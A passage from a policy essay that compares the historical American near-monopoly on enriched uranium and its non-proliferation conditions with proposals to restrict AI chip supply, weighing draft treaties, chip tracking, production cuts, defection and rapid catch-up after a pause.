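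How likely China is to retaliate depends on what it stands to lose. The MATCH Act would stop ASML from selling China immersion machines, which gives China a reason to withhold minerals from the Netherlands and the United States. A worldwide halt to EUV sales would take little from China, since it already cannot buy those machines. China might welcome the halt, because it would mainly affect the American, Taiwanese and South Korean companies that are ahead.

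## The American near-monopoly on enriched uranium

The United States controlled the supply of reactor fuel, and from the 1950s it sold enriched uranium on conditions meant to stop buyers from making nuclear weapons. That aim is closer to restraining AI by controlling chips than Japan's and China's aim of winning disputes with other governments by restricting their materials.

### Enrichment, reactors and bombs

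Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, whose atoms split easily enough to sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The most common type of reactor needs fuel with about 3 per cent uranium-235, and a bomb typically needs about 90 per cent. Raising the proportion, called enrichment, is difficult because the two kinds are chemically the same and their atoms differ in weight by only about 1 per cent. Plants turn the uranium into a gas and use the difference in weight to separate them. In gaseous diffusion, pumps push the gas through a long series of porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. A gas centrifuge spins the gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall. Diffusion uses enormous amounts of electricity and is economical only on a very large scale, while centrifuge plants can be smaller.

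The same enrichment process makes reactor fuel and bomb material. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. Reactor fuel has about 32, so enrichment has already removed about three-quarters of the uranium-238. A small plant can therefore make bomb material several times faster from reactor fuel than from natural uranium.

American control of enriched uranium could never block every path to a weapon, because a country can also make a bomb without enrichment. Reactors turn some of their uranium-238 into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can extract from the used fuel, and some reactors run on natural uranium. Britain made its first bomb this way in 1952, according to *A history of non-proliferation efforts* from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

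### Cheap fuel with conditions

The United States built its enrichment plants for weapons and at first tried to keep the technology to itself. A 1946 law cut off even Britain. American officials also secretly tried to control the world's usable uranium, but gave up when it turned out to exist in too many places. In 1953, after the Soviet Union and Britain had both tested bombs, President Eisenhower changed course and offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear power.

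By then the plants could make far more enriched uranium than the American military needed. The United States sold or leased the surplus under agreements with other governments. It made 22 of these agreements in 1955 alone, according to *Nuclear Fuel Assurance*, a history of the fuel market written at MIT (Neff and Jacoby, 1979). Buyers agreed to use the fuel only for peaceful purposes, accept inspections, and get American approval before reprocessing the fuel or passing it to another country. A reactor replaces between a fifth and a third of its fuel each year, so a buyer that broke the rules risked being unable to refuel.

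The United States sold the fuel but kept the enrichment technology secret, much as Khan later proposed selling China chips but not chipmaking machines. It also discouraged competitors. In 1955 it objected to British help for a French enrichment plant, and the talks collapsed. When six European countries considered a joint commercial plant, the United States offered them cheap and plentiful fuel, and the project lost support. France still built its own plant, which began operating in stages from 1964, because it wanted nuclear weapons and was willing to pay for an independent supply. SIPRI concludes that American policy delayed the spread of enrichment without stopping it.

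### The halt to new contracts in 1974

For years, American contracts let customers order whatever a reactor needed and confirm delivery dates only six months ahead. In January 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the enrichment plants, announced that customers would have to commit eight years before they needed a reactor's first load of fuel, with heavy penalties for cancelling. Orders poured in anyway. In June 1974 the Commission stopped taking them and reportedly returned customers' cheques, according to Squassoni, in *The 1978 Nuclear Nonproliferation Act*.

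Foreign customers suffered most. The table uses Neff and Jacoby's figures for July 1974 to show how much reactor capacity customers wanted to fuel under the new terms.

| Customers | Contracts signed | Requests unfilled | Share unfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 124,000 MW | 16,000 MW | 11% |
| Foreign | 42,000 MW | 75,000 MW | 64% |

The Commission later accepted some of these requests and offered the remaining customers contracts that depended on the United States recycling plutonium in its own reactors. President Nixon then promised to honour those contracts whether or not the recycling took place.

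The halt was an unintended result of planning, like TSMC's chip shortage, and had nothing to do with preventing the spread of weapons. The three American plants had sold all their capacity, and the government wanted private companies to build all further plants, which would save it $7–9 billion by 1985. In the US State Department's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group*, a secret study from December 1974, officials wrote that fuel sales gave the United States influence even over reactors that other countries had built. They warned that the "contracting gap" was driving foreign customers to use other suppliers and build their own plants.

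Enrichment plants can make somewhat more fuel without new equipment if customers supply more natural uranium. For each kilogram of fuel, a plant needs

(f − w) / (n − w) kilograms of natural uranium

where f, n and w are the percentages of uranium-235 in the fuel, the natural uranium and the waste. With 3 per cent fuel and 0.2 per cent left in the waste, this comes to 5.5 kilograms. If the plant leaves 0.3 per cent in the waste, it needs 6.6 kilograms but does about a fifth less work, so it can make about a quarter more fuel. American officials were already suggesting such a change by the end of 1974, but it could not keep up with the growth in demand they expected.

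The halt shut down no reactors, because the United States honoured its existing contracts. Even when a reorganisation of the Commission stopped American fuel exports for nine months in 1975, customers had time before they ran short. Neff and Jacoby estimated that most countries with large nuclear programmes could lose their enrichment supply for several years before power output fell much, because they held stocks and fuel takes a long time to make. For oil, they put the delay at three months or less. The halt was damaging because it made customers doubt that they could get fuel in the 1980s for the reactors they were ordering.

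### How far American unreliability created Urenco and Eurodif

Two European companies ended the near-monopoly. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded Urenco, which uses centrifuges. France led Eurodif, which used diffusion.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1970 | Urenco founded; European companies begin ordering enrichment from the Soviet Union |
| 1972 | Eurodif chartered |
| January 1973 | United States announces stricter contracts |
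| 1974 | United States stops taking orders; Eurodif decides to build a large plant |
| 1976 | Urenco's first commercial deliveries |
| 1979 | Eurodif's first commercial deliveries |

The halt came too late to have caused either venture. *Spinning into Europe* (2002), a study of British government documents, traces Urenco to the 1960s, when Britain was trying to join the Common Market. British ministers hoped to weaken France's leading role in Europe by working with only the Germans and the Dutch. They also wanted a European source of enriched uranium, even if this strained relations with the United States.

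Commercial rivalry was another motive. German and French companies had begun to compete with American reactor makers and did not want their customers to depend on American fuel. Hansard (1971), the record of the British parliament, confirms that the United States offered that year to discuss sharing diffusion technology with its allies. The Europeans balked because American companies would keep access to centrifuges, which were more competitive. So they were worried about depending on the United States before it had turned anyone away.

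The halt made those worries look justified. Squassoni writes that it "validated" the earlier decisions, and Neff and Jacoby think it encouraged more customers to commit to Soviet and European suppliers. It may also have helped persuade Eurodif's members to pay for their plant. Brazil responded most directly, quickly agreeing to buy reactors, an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant from West Germany after learning that the United States would not supply it. But Brazil had wanted its own technology for much longer. Burr's *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology* describes how it secretly sent chemists to West Germany in the early 1950s to learn about centrifuges.

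American unreliability therefore played a larger part in winning customers for Urenco and Eurodif than in the creation of the two suppliers. Without the halt, both would probably still have existed, but they might have grown more slowly.

The next table shows how the American position changed, using figures from Neff and Jacoby, The Christian Science Monitor's *Enriching uranium for nuclear fuel*, the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, and Sobalvarro (2025). The figures measure different things, and those for 1981 appear to leave out the Soviet Union, so they show the direction of the change better than its size.

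| Date | American position | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Contracts serving about 90% of non-communist demand | Neff and Jacoby |
| Early 1981 | About two-thirds of enrichment capacity; Eurodif and Urenco had nearly one-third | The Christian Science Monitor |
| 1990 | One of four main producers open to most utilities | Nuclear Engineering International |
| 2028 (forecast) | American plants supply 30–35% of American needs | Sobalvarro |

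The United States still had about 90 per cent of the market five years after the halt, because fuel contracts were long-term and new plants took years to build. Its later decline had other causes too. E&E News' *Nuclear fuel crisis could foil industry's US revival* reports that the privatised American company closed its last large-scale operations in 2013, and that demand collapsed after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan.

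### What the conditions achieved

The conditions brought inspectors into countries that might otherwise have kept them out. By 1979 India, Pakistan, Israel, Brazil and South Africa had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Yet the governments of such countries had opened many civilian nuclear facilities to international inspection in return for foreign help. This is the best evidence that a supplier can limit how buyers use a technology while still selling it to them.

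Inspections did not cover everything. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. The reactor ran on natural uranium, so the United States could not use its hold on enrichment to control it. Soon afterwards, France agreed to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. Under American pressure, South Korea cancelled its order, but Pakistan and Brazil refused to give up their deals. South Korea relied on American military protection, so its decision is weak evidence of the power of fuel supply alone.

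Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 (*Public Law 95-242*). To keep buying American fuel, countries without nuclear weapons had to open all their peaceful nuclear facilities to inspection, even those that used nothing American. They also needed American consent to reprocess the fuel, enrich it further or pass it on. The act promised "a reliable supply of nuclear fuel" to countries that followed non-proliferation policies. But its conditions also applied to existing agreements after a transition of about two years, and countries such as Spain and Yugoslavia took the demand to renegotiate as another sign that the United States was unreliable. GAO, the American government's auditor, found in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* that the law had achieved little in the short term.

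By then buyers could get fuel elsewhere. The United States stopped fuelling India's Tarapur reactors in 1980 because India would not open all its facilities to inspection. The reactors never shut down for lack of fuel, Squassoni reports, because France, then China and later Russia supplied them. The American condition had much more effect after the main nuclear exporters jointly adopted it in 1992. India eventually ran short of uranium and had to run some of its other reactors well below capacity.

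Canada, a major source of natural uranium, had more success on its own. In 1977 it stopped exports to Japan and the European Community until they accepted stricter terms. No power station lost output, but the embargo tied up contracts worth more than $300 million, and Canadian mining companies pressed for a settlement. Within about a year Japan gave Canada a veto over reprocessing. The Europeans agreed only to consult Canada before reprocessing.

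The United States also tried to slow the reprocessing of spent nuclear fuel everywhere, including at home. In 1977 President Carter indefinitely postponed commercial reprocessing in the United States and asked other countries to do the same, but Britain and France expanded theirs. Critics abroad accused the United States of trying to hold back competitors, since it was behind in the advanced reactors that would use the recovered plutonium. A government that wants to slow frontier AI everywhere could face the same suspicion, even if it restricts its own companies first.

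### How far the comparison with chips holds

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agreement on chips modelled on the nuclear one and argues that chip supply is more concentrated than nuclear supply. Each nuclear item under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three. But the nuclear figures are for today's industry. In the 1960s, the United States was essentially the only commercial supplier of enriched uranium to non-communist countries, and it later lost that near-monopoly.

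Chipmaking technology is a stronger chokepoint than uranium enrichment, mainly because it is harder to copy. The National Security Archive, citing the researcher Scott Kemp, describes a team of no more than 15 people that learned to build and run centrifuges within 15 months. In *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012), Kemp counts at least twenty countries that have built or acquired the technology. China's EUV project, by contrast, employs thousands of engineers and had not produced a working chip by the end of 2025. Centrifuges also spread through theft. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan stole blueprints from Urenco's Dutch plant in the mid-1970s, and Pakistan used them to build a secret enrichment plant within a few years. New suppliers therefore reduced American influence and also gave thieves another place to steal the technology. A second maker of EUV machines would create a similar risk, though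 stolen drawings would be much harder to use.

Uranium is easier to inspect than chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compares how much nuclear material enters a facility with how much leaves, and reactor fuel needs further processing before anyone can use it in a bomb. Inspectors can count chips too, but the same chips can run a chatbot for customers one day and train a frontier model the next, so a supplier would find it harder to sell them for harmless uses only. Even nuclear inspections took a long time to develop. The IAEA was founded in 1957 but had no standard agreement for full inspections until the early 1970s.

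A supply cutoff would also affect data centres differently from reactors, which use up their fuel and eventually stop without more. Data centres can keep running the chips they have. Belfield argues that chips are hard to stockpile because new generations soon make them uncompetitive. That is a good argument when one country is denied chips while others keep buying them, but in a worldwide halt nobody would have newer chips, so the old ones would stay competitive for longer.

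Strong demand for chips probably makes a monopoly on them harder to keep than the near-monopoly on enriched uranium. The United States sold enriched uranium below cost, which left competitors little to gain, and by the late 1970s the expected boom in reactors had faded. Italy's planned share of Eurodif's output could have fuelled 23,000 megawatts of reactors, but the country expected to have at most 4,000 by the mid-1980s. Eurodif's members put off a second plant. TSMC, by contrast, earns high profits and still cannot fill its orders, so a competitor that made equally good chips would easily find customers.

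## Proposals for governments to restrict chip supply together

The American condition on uranium sales had much more effect once the other main exporters adopted it in 1992, because buyers had fewer alternatives. Restrictions on AI chips could likewise have more effect if governments imposed them jointly, since a developer refused by one supplier could not simply go to another. Unlike suppliers, governments can also send inspectors into data centres and limit what owners do with the chips they already have.

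Joint action also weakens the main argument against slowing down, which is that a rival will carry on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next country would probably need a couple of years. But a joint pause requires each government to convince the others that it is not cheating.

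### What the proposals would do

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until developers know how to make it safe. That could take decades. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, limits training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use:

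- Governments ban runs above 10²⁴ operations.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Smaller runs need no approval.

The upper limit is low. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train by Belfield's figures, 20 times the limit.

To enforce the limits, each government would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a monitored facility. Owners would keep their chips and could go on running existing models. Smaller clusters could stay where they are because they are too slow to be useful for a banned run. At half its theoretical speed, a cluster of 16 H100s would need

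10²⁴ / (16 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 63 million seconds

or two years, to reach the upper limit.

Inspectors would also follow every new AI chip from the fab to the data centre, and factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could buy chips from each other fairly freely, but the American and Chinese governments would both have to approve every sale of chipmaking machines. Countries outside the treaty would normally get neither chips nor machines. The two governments could also cap yearly chip production, allowing enough to replace old chips and expand modestly. If smuggling proved impossible to stop, Scher and colleagues would consider banning new AI chips. Their treaty would therefore rely mainly on controlling how people use chips, with stricter limits on production available if needed.

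In April 2026 the AI researcher David Krueger proposed going much further by dismantling the compute supply chain. Governments would get rid of AI chips and the factories that make them, ideally under an international agreement with inspections. They could compensate the companies and offer high prices for any chips still missing. They might also have to watch people who had worked in the industry, in case someone tried to rebuild it in secret. By comparison, Senator Bernie Sanders' call for a moratorium on building data centres would leave existing chips and factories in operation.

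*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), a project of the AI Safety Camp research programme, describes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines a chip registry, checks on buyers, export controls, production quotas and limits built into the chips themselves. For example, a chip might stop working after a set number of operations. The paper mostly organises existing ideas and leaves the exact limits to an expert panel, which would lower them as algorithms improved.

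Chips with such limits do not exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design that spreads 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each of which counts down a usage allowance. With at most 40,000 transistors per block, they would take up about 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5 per cent. The obstacle is time. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such features and another four years to get them into enough chips. On that estimate, governments that started now would have a working pause mechanism between 2032 and 2034, whereas they could stop chip production without any of this technology.

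The newest proposal would let chip production continue. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, recommends a "Plan A" in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *Introducing Plan A*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, auditors in chip factories would make sure that new chips went to monitored data centres. Each country could then be confident that at least 98.5 per cent of the other's chips were in these data centres.

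| Proposal | Existing chips | Chip factories | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Clusters above 16 H100s go to monitored sites | Inspectors track output; governments may cap it | Banned above 10²⁴ operations |
| Krueger | Governments remove them | Governments close them | Impossible at large scale without chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Owners register them | Quotas | Blocked above a limit that a panel revises |
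| AI Futures Project | At least 98.5% in monitored sites | Auditors track output, which keeps growing | Allowed up to a ceiling that rises over time |

In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one participant preferred to restrict the supply of compute heavily and expected this to buy 15 to 30 years in many cases. That seems optimistic. Suppose superintelligence is four years away while chips grow 2.5-fold and algorithms improve threefold each year. Effective compute then still has to grow by a factor of

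(2.5 × 3)⁴ ≈ 3,200

A halt in new chips would lengthen the wait by 15 to 30 years only if algorithms improved just 1.3- to 1.5-fold a year. The estimate therefore assumes that a chip shortage would severely slow algorithmic research, which is possible but unproven.

No government or AI company seems to have formally proposed cutting chip production to slow AI everywhere. American rules have come closer to the tracking such a cut would need. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes conditions that the United States attached to some chip sales to China in January 2026. Chipmakers have to check the identity of their customers and their customers' customers, certify that the chips are physically secure, and have an outside laboratory test the chips' performance.

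Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would build on export controls of this kind. Countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation. Access to chips would give countries an incentive to regulate AI, much as access to reactor fuel gave them an incentive to accept nuclear inspections. AI development would slow down only if the regulations required it.

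### How governments could lose the option

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett, a co-author of the draft treaty, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. The paper lists 15 ways this could happen and assesses how reversible each one is. Several directly involve chips.

| What happens | Why restraint gets harder | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
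| Chips spread, or owners hide them | Governments cannot find enough of them | With difficulty |
| Chip production spreads | Inspectors have more factories to watch | With difficulty |
| Developers learn to train one model across many small clusters | Each cluster can stay below the limit | With difficulty |
| Algorithms keep improving | Small, unmonitored clusters become powerful enough | Almost impossible |
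| Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | It can run on a few chips | Almost impossible |

Most AI chips are in a few large data centres, which helps inspectors. But as the total stock grows, even a small share of it can be a dangerous number of chips. Smuggled chips are especially hard to find because they leave no ordinary sales records. Even governments with nothing to hide may refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centres.

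Better algorithms would also undermine the exemption for small clusters. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of c each year, the limit of 16 H100s would have to shrink to a single H100 after

ln 16 / ln c years

That is two and a half years if c is 3, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, and just over a year if c is 10. Their treaty therefore also restricts research on making general AI more capable. They think few enough people can contribute to this research that they could be monitored, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Monitoring would be much harder if AI systems could do the research themselves.

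Stopping chip production does little to contain a dangerous model that already exists. The largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and training leaves copies on many machines, so a developer that deleted a model could not prove to other governments that every copy was gone. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help to develop a harmful successor. By that definition, a dangerous model could be developed soon, since METR estimates that AI assistance accounts for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration.

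Barnett concedes that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance and recommends acting early. On its own, that argument could justify almost any restriction at any time. It is more persuasive when applied to the measures he actually recommends, which impose relatively little burden, such as tracking chips and selling small customers access to cloud computing instead of chips.

### Concentrated production and secure supply

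*The Closing Window* also recommends keeping chip production concentrated. If nearly all new chips come from a few factories, inspectors can record them before they reach customers. Every additional producer means more factories to inspect and possibly another government to persuade. Barnett therefore proposes selling chipmaking machines only to countries likely to accept inspections later.

Many governments want a less concentrated supply chain, because concentration makes it vulnerable to war, blackmail and accidents. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the United States could build superintelligence securely, warns that most AI chip fabrication and packaging takes place in Taiwan, and that key data centre parts come from China, which could use them for spying or sabotage. It adds that moving these supply chains to the United States would take years.

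The two aims do not always conflict. TSMC's fabs in Arizona spread production to another country but not to another company, and inspectors could visit them as easily as fabs in Taiwan. The conflict becomes serious when a country can make advanced chips without foreign help. A government that fears a blockade of Taiwan wants that independence, but it would also let the country leave an agreement and keep producing chips. At present, a country that left would risk losing foreign machines, memory or materials. Scher and colleagues want American and Chinese consent for machine sales partly because a country might join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw.

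Export controls can also undermine the concentration they are meant to protect, since they give China an incentive to build its own supply chain. An agreement that guaranteed China some chips might weaken that incentive, though China would have to trust the guarantee for many years.

### Who would hold the power

*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* argues that whoever controlled the world's compute could use it to create a permanent authoritarian society. It also rejects the comparison between AI chips and uranium. A government can make sure that uranium goes only into power stations without monitoring electricity users, but AI chips have countless legitimate uses. The essay's author, who advised the American government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a way to block only dangerous uses without invading users' privacy, and concluded that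 there probably isn't one.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse chip tracking and the monitoring of researchers, but argue that without an agreement, one to ten people might control superintelligence. They would limit abuse by sharing control among countries, defining the authorities' powers narrowly and making their work transparent.

Astral Codex Ten compares Plan A's rules to those for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies have to register and accept inspections, but most people never notice. The comparison is a good answer to the fear that chip rules would mean watching everyone's computer. But controlling Xanax doesn't let anyone dominate a country, so the comparison doesn't address the power of the people in charge. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A covers in detail how governments would see each other's compute but includes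 little on how they would make decisions. In Scher and colleagues' treaty, the United States and China are at first the only members of the council that makes the main decisions, and each has a veto.

Cutting chip production would distribute power differently from monitoring chip use. If governments only stopped the production of new chips, they would strengthen the few American companies that own most of the existing ones. Krueger's plan would leave far fewer chips for a government or company to control. But governments would need great power while carrying it out, and the plan would require some monitoring of former chip workers for years afterwards.

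### Lost benefits and ordinary computing

Restricting AI could slow progress in medicine and science, and investors would lose money. Scher and colleagues acknowledge these drawbacks, and their proposed treaty would let people keep using existing models and allow exceptions for safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that people have to avoid the risks if they want "to actually benefit from that growth and abundance". Whether that argument persuades someone depends on how large they think the risks are. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand will accept a much shorter delay than someone who puts it at one in ten.

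A cut in chip production would hurt users more than a ban on large training runs, because companies need chips to run existing models for more customers. More efficient methods could make up for some of the missing chips, but a treaty that restricted AI research might slow their development.

The effect on phones and laptops depends on where in the supply chain governments act. AI chips have large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits that inspectors can use to tell them from phone chips, so limits on finished AI chips need not affect phones. Astral Codex Ten cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could arrange in secret. If production of consumer devices were on course to double, Plan A might call for limiting it or redesigning the chips so that they could not train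 AI.

Other restrictions would affect more products. *Bring ban faster SIMD semiconductors into the Overton window* proposes restricting chips that apply one instruction to many pieces of data at once. These include graphics cards for games and scientific computing, though the paper predicts little harm to other industries. Krueger argues that consumers would lose little except AI if computer hardware went back a decade, since phones and laptops have not improved much recently. He may be right about what most people would notice, but closing the most advanced fabs would also deprive ordinary servers and personal computers of their best processors.

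### Defection

A country might sign an agreement but run a secret project. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and below 100, finding one may be quite difficult. They also propose inspections at short notice, rewards for whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. A country caught cheating would face sanctions, and other governments might eventually disrupt its project by force.

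Even a small share of undeclared chips could matter. China had the equivalent of about 1.9 million H100s at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. If 1.5 per cent of these, or about 28,000, worked together at half speed, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in about ten hours. Plan A would allow much larger training runs, so hidden chips on this scale would threaten it less than they would threaten Scher and colleagues' stricter limit.

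A country could also leave a training agreement openly, without trying to evade inspectors. It could then seize the chips in its own data centres and begin a large training run at once, unless other countries could disable the chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments had dismantled the chips and the supply chain. They still prefer to keep the chips, because they want people to go on benefiting from existing AI and think strong verification and enforcement would be enough.

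### Rapid catch-up after a restriction ends

If governments stop large training runs but let factories keep making chips, developers will have far more compute when the restriction ends. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* applies this objection to Plan A, under which the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The concern is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly develop better AI systems. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make one about five times as fast. If compute has grown by a factor of g, the explosion is faster by a factor of

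5^(log₁₀ g)

This comes to 25 in 2033 and about 600 in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040, so people would have far less time to react, even with the extra years to prepare.

A cut in chip production prevents most of this build-up. The table applies the formula to four five-year policies. It assumes that chip stocks were growing 2.5-fold a year before each policy began and sets the starting stock to 1.

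| Policy | Chip stock after 5 years | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ban large training runs; chip stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year | 98 | 15 days |
| Ban them and hold yearly chip output steady | 4 | 4.6 months |
| Ban them and stop making AI chips | 1 | 1 year |
| Ban them, stop making AI chips and retire a fifth of the stock each year | 0.33 | 2.2 years |

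The exact lengths are not reliable, because the fivefold estimate is a forecast of something that has never happened. The growth in chips is also uncertain, because companies that could not train larger models might buy fewer chips, although they would still want them to serve customers. But a 98-fold increase is so much larger than no increase that the policies would have very different results under almost any estimate.

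Untried methods can build up even if chip production stops. Under Plan A, companies publish their research and a joint body decides which algorithms are too dangerous to use. Forethought points out that a country that broke the agreement could use all the forbidden algorithms at once. A chip shortage would help only by limiting researchers' experiments. The research restrictions in Scher and colleagues' treaty address the problem more directly, if governments can enforce them.

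How fast chip stocks recover depends on what governments did to the fabs. Fabs left idle but in good condition could return to their old output fairly soon, which in this example would add about 60 per cent to the original stock in a year. New chip designs developed in the meantime would raise that figure. If governments had dismantled the fabs and their suppliers, recovery could take a decade or more, even if everyone agreed it was safe to continue.
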